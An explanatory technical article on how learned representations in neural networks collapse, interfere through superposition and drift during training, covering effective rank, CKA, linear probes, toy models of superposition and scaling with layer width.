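# How learned representations in neural networks lose detail, interfere and drift

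## What a representation is and how its loss or movement is measured

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and outputs the results. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations, and the vector of these activations is the layer's representation of that input. An image classifier has one vector per layer for each picture, while a language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has one vector per layer for each token. Later layers receive only these vectors, so if two inputs produce identical vectors at one layer, the later layers compute identical outputs for both.

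Representations change throughout training. They lose some detail, properties stored in the same space interfere with one another, and information sometimes survives in a form that older tools can no longer read. These problems look similar from the outside, because in each case something that worked stops working, but they need different remedies. A small adjustment to whatever reads the information is enough if it has only moved, whereas recovering lost information takes new training or an old copy of the network. Each case therefore requires finding out whether the information is gone, hard to read, or only stored differently.

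### Features, directions and training

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "the text is French". The usual working model writes the activation vector h as a sum of directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f₁ is the value of the first feature (say, 1 for French and 0 otherwise) and w₁ is its feature direction, the direction in activation space along which the network stores that value. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) base their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, on this model. They also point out that the model is hard to use in practice, mainly because researchers have no list of a trained network's features and have to estimate it.

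The dot product of h with a feature's direction, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, gives a reading of that feature. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product with w₁ returns f₁ exactly. If w₁ and w₂ overlap, with a dot product of 0.3, and the second feature has the value 2, the reading of the first is off by 0.6. This error, called interference, occurs when networks use superposition, which means storing recoverable features along overlapping directions, typically more features than the layer has dimensions.

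Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A loss function scores how wrong the outputs are. The training program computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Pretraining is the long first run on broad data, often without human labels. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes objectives such as predicting hidden words, or giving two altered copies of one picture similar vectors. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, narrower dataset.

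Training does not tie a feature to a fixed direction. If one layer's outputs rotate and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the network computes the same function, so the loss does not change. However, a separate tool fitted to the old directions is not updated to match.

The three processes in the title are distinct. Collapse is a loss of variance or of distinctions in a representation, so that vectors that used to differ become identical or nearly so. Interference makes the values in a representation harder to read without removing them. Representational drift is a change over training in how a network encodes the same information, whether or not that information survives. These processes can occur together, and one can cause another, as when features squeezed into fewer dimensions start to overlap.

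None of them is harmful by definition. Learning requires discarding some detail, and designers often intend this. A network that learns to give similar vectors to a photograph and to a cropped, recoloured copy of it becomes less sensitive to framing and colour, which helps it tell dogs from cats but makes it worse at telling ripe fruit from unripe. Overcompression is a collapse that removes distinctions a later task or reader needs. Measurements of the vectors alone can't establish whether a collapse counts as overcompression, because that depends on the later task.

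### Counting the dimensions in use

The most common measurements of collapse start from the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry measures how strongly two activations vary together around their means across many inputs. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues in descending order make up the covariance spectrum. Dividing each by their sum gives variance shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1.

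A layer with 4,000 activations may have nearly all its variance in a few dozen directions. Ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue, misses this. Two softer counts do better:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ² = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, a definition Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007. With four equal shares of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, so the effective rank is 4, and the participation ratio is 1 / (4 × 0.0625), also 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168, so the effective rank is about 1.18 and the participation ratio about 1.06, although the ordinary rank is still 4. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, and that the two are equal when K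 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. They differ when there is a long tail of small eigenvalues, to which the entropy is more sensitive.

Published values of effective rank are not always comparable, because papers calculate it differently. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) centres the activations and uses their squared singular values, which is equivalent to the definition above. *OpticalRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, normalises the plain singular values instead, which gives about 2.2 on the uneven example, compared with 1.18 for the covariance version. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of dimensions, which would turn 1.18 into 0.30. The number of inputs also limits effective rank, because a covariance matrix from 50 inputs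 has at most 49 nonzero eigenvalues, however rich the representation.

Both counts describe the shape of the spread, not its size. If every activation shrinks to a hundredth of its original distance from the mean, the shares stay the same, and so do the counts.

### What averaging removes

Several of the mechanisms that cause collapse are forms of averaging, and the law of total variance gives the exact price. For values that fall into groups,

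total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group means.

Suppose an activation takes the values 1 and 3 for two members of one class, and 7 and 9 for two members of another. The overall mean is 5 and the total variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 10. Replacing each value with its class mean gives 2, 2, 8 and 8, which reduces the variance to 9. The lost 1 is the within-class variance, and without it the activation no longer distinguishes members of the same class.

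The amount of variance lost is a poor guide to how much the loss matters here. Averaging removed 10% of the variance and all of the information that distinguished members of the same class, but it made the class easier to identify for a reader that needs only that. Late in training, a classifier can reach a similar state, called neural collapse, in which all examples of a class have nearly the same last-layer vector.

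The same law holds for whole vectors, with covariance matrices in place of variances, but it does not hold for dimension counts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines claims that language models give overly similar answers, computes the participation ratio within groups, between groups and over the pooled data, and notes that the pooled figure is not the sum of the other two. With only two classes, the class means lie on a single line, so complete averaging leaves an effective rank of 1 no matter how many dimensions the layer used before.

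### Comparing two representations

Dimension counts describe one representation at a time. Tracking how a network's representations change during training also requires comparing vectors, or whole sets of them.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths, so a vector and its double have a cosine of 1. However, an offset shared by both vectors can dominate the result. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Liu and colleagues therefore compute average cosines both before and after centring.

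Comparing one input's vector before and after further training by cosine raises another problem, since a rotation of the whole space changes the cosine and loses nothing. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a measure that avoids it, centred kernel alignment or CKA. Let X hold the centred activations of one network, one row per input, and Y those of another network, or of the same one later, for the same inputs. Linear CKA is

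CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula compares how the two networks arrange the inputs relative to one another. For each network, form the table of dot products between every pair of inputs; CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. A rotation leaves every dot product as it was, so a representation and its rotated copy score exactly 1. So do a representation and its uniformly scaled copy.

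Centered kernel alignment (CKA) changes when some directions of a representation are stretched more than others, and Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same score to any two full-rank representations once the layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs, so such an index is useless for layers that wide. The drawback of CKA's sensitivity is that its score can drop even when a simple linear map would fully restore the original representation.

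A constructed example shows what the measures miss. A code represents 100 uncorrelated features, each on its own axis and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and is then changed in four ways.

| Change to the code | Effective rank afterwards | Cosine of an input's old and new vector | CKA with the original | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all vectors together | 100 | anything from −1 to 1 | 1 | none |
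| Shrink every activation to a tenth | 100 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Multiply one feature by ten | 20 | 0.77 | 0.20 | none |
| Set one feature to zero | 99 | 0.995 | 0.995 | one feature, entirely |

In the last two rows, a harmless rescaling cuts the effective rank by four fifths and the participation ratio to 3.9, while a real deletion barely changes any of the three measures. Low CKA or a falling effective rank is therefore a reason to look further, and high CKA does not guarantee that a particular feature survived.

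### The old reader and the fresh reader

The direct way to test whether a representation still carries some piece of information is to try to read that information from it. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations of a network's layers. They blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the network so that the probes could not alter it. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations per class and picks the class with the largest sum. Its accuracy on inputs outside its training set shows how well a linear classifier can recover the label from the activations.

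Researchers can separate loss from movement with two probes. They train one before the change and apply it, unaltered, to the new activations, then train another on the new activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call these the frozen and the refit probe. If the frozen probe still works, the change did not matter for that feature. If only the refit probe works, the information moved. If both fail, the information is gone, or at least that class of probe cannot read it.

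CKA does not detect rotation, so a probe trained on the original representation is also needed. Suppose one axis carries "French" and another carries "mentions a dog", and a quarter turn moves the French feature onto the dog axis. CKA between the original and rotated representations is 1, but the old French probe's output now depends on whether the text mentions a dog.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, using networks that learn one task after another. Accuracy on the earlier task usually falls sharply in such networks. They trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on five of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 image dataset and then on the other five. Accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6% with the network's original output layer for that task (the old reader),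 but only from 85.8% to 80.1% with a fresh linear probe on the last block. So most of the roughly 22-point drop came from a mismatch between the output layer and the moved features, and just under 6 points were a loss to linear readers. An earlier group measured a CKA of 0.22 between that block's representations before and after the second task, and 0.31 for the block below, where the fresh probe lost only one percentage point.

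After longer task sequences, a fresh probe recovers less of the original accuracy. When a network had learned ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes, its first-task accuracy had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8% with the old output layer. A fresh probe reached 64.8%, so much of the information was still recoverable, but some had been lost. The apparent severity of the loss also depends on the starting point. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) cites experiments by Kim and Han that began with networks pretrained on half the dataset and found severe forgetting in the representation itself.

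A useful intermediate test falls between the two readers. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for the same pictures before and after a second task, fitted the linear map that best converted the new activations back into the old ones, and applied the old reader to the result. The map needs no labels and can restore many features at once. It recovered most of the lost accuracy, and nearly all of it for a training method that keeps the network close to its earlier outputs. For the other methods a gap remained, and a simple nonlinear map did not significantly narrow it. They also tracked finer features, using the latents of a sparse autoencoder (a model that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions), and found that none was completely lost. I would not rely on that last result, because they counted any prediction score above zero as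 survival.

The hardest claim to establish is that a feature is "gone". Strictly, this means that inputs which differ in the feature have identical vectors, so no function could tell them apart. Real activations are seldom exactly identical, and an experiment shows only that a certain kind of reader failed to recover the feature. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of models trained on genome sequences, therefore tests three kinds of reader on the same vectors. They are a linear classifier, a kernel method that can draw curved boundaries, and a small neural network. The choice of reader can decide the result. Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active features that share a single dimension, where every linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained but a simple nonlinear reader recovers nearly all of it.

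The accuracy of a newly trained probe must also be compared with a baseline, and chance is often the wrong one. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines unlearning, the attempt to make a trained network forget one class of its training data. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe recovered the class from the original network with 98.2% accuracy. A probe still reached 45.1% on a network retrained without that class, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten classes, because features learned for the other classes partly help identify this one. Several unlearning methods reduced the network's own accuracy on the class to zero, but a probe could still recover the class well. The probe's accuracy after unlearning should be compared with the 45.1% from the retrained network.

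How much a representation changes can also vary within one network. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models for information about the authorship of a text, before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. At the tokens of the text, probes fitted to one version worked almost as well on the other. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, the information was reorganised. In four of six model families, even probes fitted to the post-trained version recovered it less well there than was possible before post-training, on at least one set of texts.

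A probe is separate from the network, so its success does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with public training checkpoints, lists of six names, each paired with a task, and then asked for the task of one name. At the final checkpoint, the model answered wrongly in 272 of 400 trials, but a probe on its activations identified the right task in 225 of those.

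## Five features stored in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on synthetic inputs whose features they had chosen. Because they knew the features, they could see which ones a network represented, which directions it used for them and what happened when several were active at once.

### The model and its loss

The input x is a list of d feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a hidden vector h with only m entries, where m is smaller than d, and then rebuilds the input from h:

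h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the feature direction wᵢ, so h is the familiar sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … of scaled directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature direction. The bias b adds a constant to each result, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0. Before those last two steps, the reading for feature i is

wᵢ·h = |wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ, summed over every other feature j.

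The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training minimises the average over inputs of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors on feature i count.

Elhage and colleagues gave such a network two hidden dimensions and five features of different importance. When every feature was active on every input, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, whose columns of W shrank to zero. When the features were sparser, it stored four of them in two antipodal pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were sparser still, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The pentagon is regular if the features are equally important and each is active on 5% of inputs. A version of the network without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions, whatever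 the sparsity.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart and the others 144°, so if only the first feature is active, with value 1, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the two negative errors without changing the correct reading. A negative bias can remove the positive errors, but it also lowers the correct reading, and longer feature vectors can only partly make up for that. With squared lengths of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a value of 1 gives a reading of 1 and the other four readings are 0, but a value of 0.5 gives a reading of 0.28. Training produced a compromise, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer vectors.

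### Two features on one line

Shi and colleagues exactly solve the smallest case, which has two features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first has direction +1 and the second −1, so the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. The network outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

| x₁, x₂ | Probability at p = 0.05 | h | Output of the ReLU reader |
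|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The reader fails only when both features are active, and then it misses both, so the expected total error is 2p² = 0.005. A network that stores the first feature exactly and always outputs 0 for the second has an expected error of p = 0.05, ten times as much. That network could reduce its error slightly, to p(1 − p) = 0.0475, by outputting the second feature's average instead of 0. Sharing the line is then better when p is below 1/3, rather than below 1/2.

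R², the share of a feature's variance that a reader recovers, is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the variance. For the ReLU reader, R² is 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear reader does much worse. It can only multiply h by one number and add another, so if its estimate of x₁ rises as h goes from 0 to 1, the estimate must fall by the same amount as h goes from 0 to −1. But x₁ is usually 0 both at h = 0 and at h = −1. The covariance of x₁ and h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation, which is the best R² a linear reader can reach, is 1/2 for every p.

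For most inputs, then, h still contains the information, but a linear reader has trouble extracting it. In one input in 400, the two features are both active and h is 0, just as it is when neither is active, so no reader, linear or not, can tell the two cases apart. Guessing "neither" whenever h is 0 is right 99.7% of the time, so avoiding the collision would reduce the training loss only slightly.

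### The phase change

The best code depends on the features' importance as well as their sparsity. If the first feature in this example has an importance of 1 and the second has an importance I of at most 1, dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip and sharing the line gives a loss of (1 + I)p². Sharing is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I). That threshold is 0.5 when the features are equally important and about 0.09 when the second is a tenth as important. The two codes have the same loss at the threshold, but the best direction for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1 as p falls below it. Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change, by analogy with ice melting, where a small change in temperature produces a different structure.

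They looked for it in trained networks by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which each feature was active from 100% down to 1%. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The map of results had distinct regions in which the network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. A similar jump appeared with the pentagon. When they made one of its features rarer, the other four directions moved toward it, and past a certain point the network dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs.

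Not all the boundaries are sharp. Tom McGrath, whose comment appears alongside the paper, solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, without the bias, and found that the best weights change smoothly along some boundaries. This explains a blurred region in the map. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sorts larger networks with equally important features by an effective number of represented features, the participation ratio of the lengths of the feature vectors. If this number is at most m, the directions can all be at right angles. Between m and d, some features overlap and others are left out. At d, the network represents every feature.

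### Inputs that become identical

Three features stored in two dimensions, with unit directions 120° apart, can be misread or lost, depending on how many are active. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active with value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, which gives the correct values. If two features are active with value t, the readings are t/2, t/2 and −t, so the network outputs both at half strength. The only change to the input that leaves h unchanged is adding the same amount to all three features, so anyone who knows that at least one feature is 0 can still recover the correct values from h. If all three are active with value t, the directions cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input. This happens however large t is, so the error has no upper limit.

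Correlated features can lose information more systematically. When two features tend to be active together, the network gives them perpendicular directions if there is room and otherwise places them close together. If there is too little capacity for both, it merges features a and b by storing the combination (a + b)/√2 and dropping (a − b)/√2. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with six features in three pairs, where the two features in each pair were always active on the same inputs but with unrelated values. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became denser, each pair collapsed onto a single direction. The hidden vector then still carries the pair's combined strength but not how it divides between the two features.

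McGrath found that even uncorrelated features can merge this way. When two independent features are both important and often active, the best one-dimensional code can give each a weight of about 0.71. An input with only the first feature active then gets the same code as one with only the second. He called this the "confused feature" regime. Features that rarely occur together can be stored with much less error, and the networks tend to place them in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference.

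### How much overlap is unavoidable

When d unit-length directions share m dimensions, their overlaps cannot all be small. Collect their dot products in the d × d matrix G = WᵀW. Each diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal sums to d, and so do the eigenvalues. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because W has only m rows. The squares of all the entries in G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at d/m each. That minimum is m(d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal gives

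total squared overlap ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

For five directions in two dimensions, the lower bound on the total squared overlap is 25/2 − 5 = 7.5, counting each pair twice. A regular pentagon reaches this bound. Each direction has a squared overlap of 0.095 with two of the others and 0.655 with the remaining two, which adds up to 1.5 per direction and 7.5 for all five.

The bound also explains why the network without a ReLU gains nothing from superposition. Suppose the five features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Reading them by taking dot products with the pentagon's directions gives an expected total squared error of 7.5. The best linear reader reduces this to d − m = 3. Storing two features perfectly and dropping the other three also gives an error of 3, so the pentagon has no advantage for a linear reader. Storing the extra features becomes worthwhile when the features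 are sparse and the reader is nonlinear.

### Dividing the dimensions among features

The total does not show which features bear the overlap. For that, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature itself. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair of equal length and 1/2.5 = 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon. A dropped feature counts as 0. The capacities in a layer never add up to more than m, so capacity works as a budget of dimensions.

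Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity in a network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and found that the features' capacities clustered at particular fractions. Besides 1/2 and 2/5, there were clusters at 2/3 (triangles), 3/4 (tetrahedra) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which are cubes with one face twisted by 45°). Each shape occupied its own subspace, at right angles to the others, so its features interfered only with one another. The researchers suspected that such regular shapes were partly peculiar to their model.

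*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains where the fractions come from. It studies the matrix WWᵀ, which acts on the hidden space and stretches different directions by different factors. In the paper's example, three features form a triangle and two form an antipodal pair, together filling three dimensions. If the features have unit length, the matrix stretches the triangle's plane by 3/2 and the pair's line by 2. Each feature's capacity is the reciprocal of its stretch factor, which is 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair. The paper proves that when features use up all the capacity in the toy model, each one lies entirely in a subspace that the matrix stretches by a single factor. The possible arrangements then form a discrete set that includes the polygons, tetrahedra and antiprisms.

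Scherlis and colleagues worked out how to divide capacity among features in a simpler model that computes a weighted sum of squared features. In the best allocation, giving any feature slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a full dimension if its weight in the target exceeds some threshold λ, and the model drops it if its weight is below 2λ/(k − 1). Features in between share dimensions. Here k is the kurtosis, which for features with mean 0 is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. At k = 3, the value for a bell curve, the two limits coincide, so no features share dimensions. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then equally likely to be +a or −a, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing starts to help when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, features with weights between about 0.11λ and λ share dimensions.

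The trade-off in this model resembles the one in the ReLU network, but the overlapping features here form one large, irregular block instead of many small shapes. This is a good reason not to expect pentagons in every network that uses superposition.

### Mixed neurons in a layer with room to spare

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and superposition is only one possible cause. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "French" on one neuron and "mentions a dog" on the other. Rotating the code by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, one to 0.71(French + dog) and the other to 0.71(French − dog). The neurons are now harder to interpret, but the feature directions are still at right angles, each feature still has a capacity of 1, and a dot product still reads each feature exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlap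 between feature directions and the existence of a reader that recovers the features, without referring to neurons.

Directions can also overlap in a layer that has room for all of them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. In an effect called incidental polysemanticity, random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports that such collisions can leave polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. Extra neurons are a weak protection. In a simplified calculation where each of 100 features settles at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would still be expected to share a neuron.

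Incomplete training can look like superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the toy experiments with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, where every feature should end up with its own dimension. In the first run, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% at 0.99. The cause was too little training, since the network has few chances to learn to separate features that rarely appear.

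If features overlap because they outnumber the dimensions, removing the overlap requires a wider layer or fewer features. If the layer has room for every feature, a different starting point or longer training may be enough. In a comment on the original paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer describe a training and initialisation method that gave toy networks single-feature neurons, in some limits apparently without reducing performance.

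### Storing features and computing with them

If only a fixed number of yes-or-no features are active at a time, the width needed to store them grows with the logarithm of the total number of features, so squaring the total only doubles the width. The width depends more strongly on k, the number of features active at once. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that a single linear reader, accurate on every input with up to k active features, needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of h need a width of only about k times a logarithm. If instead each feature has a fixed probability of being active, k grows along with the number of features, and a layer can store only a number of features proportional to its width.

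A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a separate circuit for each feature takes two neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network learned to use the same neurons for several features and handled more features than it had neurons, though only approximately. Some neurons affected one output more than another. For example, a neuron might receive 2x₁ − x₂/2 and add half its output to the first result and twice its output to the second. When x₂ = −1, it correctly adds 1 to the second result and only 0.25 to the first. When x₁ = 1, it correctly adds 1 to the first result but wrongly adds 4 to the second. Another neuron then pushes the second result below zero, and the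 final ReLU sets it to zero.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network can need far more neurons to compute with features than to store them. In their main task, a network outputs a list of d′ logical ANDs, each equal to 1 when both features in some pair are active. A single architecture must be able to produce the outputs in any order, depending on its weights. There are d′! orders, so the weights must hold about d′ log d′ bits to specify one. A layer of width m has about m² weights, so if the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are fixed, m must grow at least as fast as √(d′ log d′). For a million outputs, specifying the order takes about 18.5 million bits, which requires at least 4,300 neurons in a single square layer with one bit per weight. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to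 the bound when at most two inputs are active. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the result as an exponential gap between how many features a layer can store and how many computations a network of the same size can perform.

The bound applies to an architecture that must handle a family of tasks, and a single fixed task may need a much smaller network. Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how one layer can compute the AND of every pair among d superposed features with a width of roughly √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of them are active. The AND of a particular pair can be read by averaging the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes activate the same neurons, but these errors largely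 average out if few features are active. The result concerns very large networks. Even for inputs that are not in superposition, the stated width grows with the eighth power of log d, and that factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

Neither proof shows that training would find such a solution. Shi and colleagues trace a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that its loss was lower than that of a network handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, and took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the training target had included an extra linear term, and that the advantage disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean target, and in their experiments the result depended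 on the loss. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the other half. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all of them through shared neurons, using five to seven neurons per feature, but its outputs were on average about a fifth too small.

Hänni and colleagues showed that a probe can read the AND of any two features from suitable random layers, so finding an AND with a probe doesn't show that training produced it.

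### What the toy model assumes

The basic experiments use independent, equally sparse features that are never negative, and each feature has one direction. The network only has to reproduce its input, and its decoder must use the same directions as its encoder. Several of these choices affect the result. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that when features are equally common, the learned directions sometimes nearly form an arrangement in which all pairs overlap equally and the total overlap is as small as possible. In earlier work with unequal frequencies, only the more common features formed such an arrangement.

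The ReLU is easier to replace. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses a version that has no bias and raises each reading to an odd power. Cubing also suppresses small errors, since it leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but reduces an interference of 0.3 to 0.027.

An unlimited supply of training data is a stronger assumption. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed datasets. The network had two hidden dimensions, and the data had 10,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand. They also rescaled every input to the same length. On small datasets the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had memorised the examples instead of learning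 the features. On large datasets it stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. As the dataset grew between these two regimes, the error on new inputs rose before it fell.

Jermyn repeated the experiment and saw the same three regimes, although his networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn features, not 5,000 as in the original. He found that the switch came when each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data, regardless of how sparse it was, though the pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions. With 10,000 examples, some of his networks briefly learned features but lost them by the end of training.

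## Interference between features in trained language models

Researchers can only estimate the features of a trained language model, unlike those of a toy network, so any overlap they compute is between estimated features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

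The output layer is easier to study because anyone with the weights can read its directions exactly. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, stored as a row of weights, and a language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of its last activation vector with each row. There are usually more than 50,000 of these directions in at most a few thousand dimensions, so they must overlap.

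### How error should fall with width

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether superposition could explain this. They trained the toy network on up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency and varied its hidden width m from 8 to 1,024. To control superposition without changing the data, they adjusted weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Ordinary decay shrank the directions of rare features to zero, but the network kept all the features when they reversed the rule to push every direction towards length 1.

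In the first outcome, called weak superposition, a network of width m represents roughly the m most common features and drops the others. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

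In strong superposition every feature has a direction, and the error comes from overlap. For d features, dividing the toy model's lower bound on total squared overlap by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives

average squared overlap ≥ (d − m) / (m(d − 1)) ≈ 1/m when d is much larger than m.

A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m. When one feature is active, the squared error in reading another is proportional to their squared overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m. The number of features and their frequencies hardly affect this scaling. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell as m to the power −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequency.

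This breaks down if a few features are much more common than the rest. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all overlap equally at the minimum level. The network gave about m²/2 common features small overlaps and the rare ones larger overlaps. The measured exponent was about 2(α − 1) whenever that exceeded 1. Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it.

Widening a network with weak superposition lets it store features that were missing from its hidden vector. If superposition is strong, the features already have directions, and the extra width makes them easier to read.

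### What the open models show

Language models train on a different loss, the negative log probability of the correct token, but Liu and colleagues argue that the same scaling should apply. If the final vector points exactly along the correct token's row, each other token gets a score proportional to its overlap with that row. Positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, so the part of the loss that depends on width comes mainly from the squared overlaps. This argument leaves out any mistakes the earlier layers make in producing the final vector.

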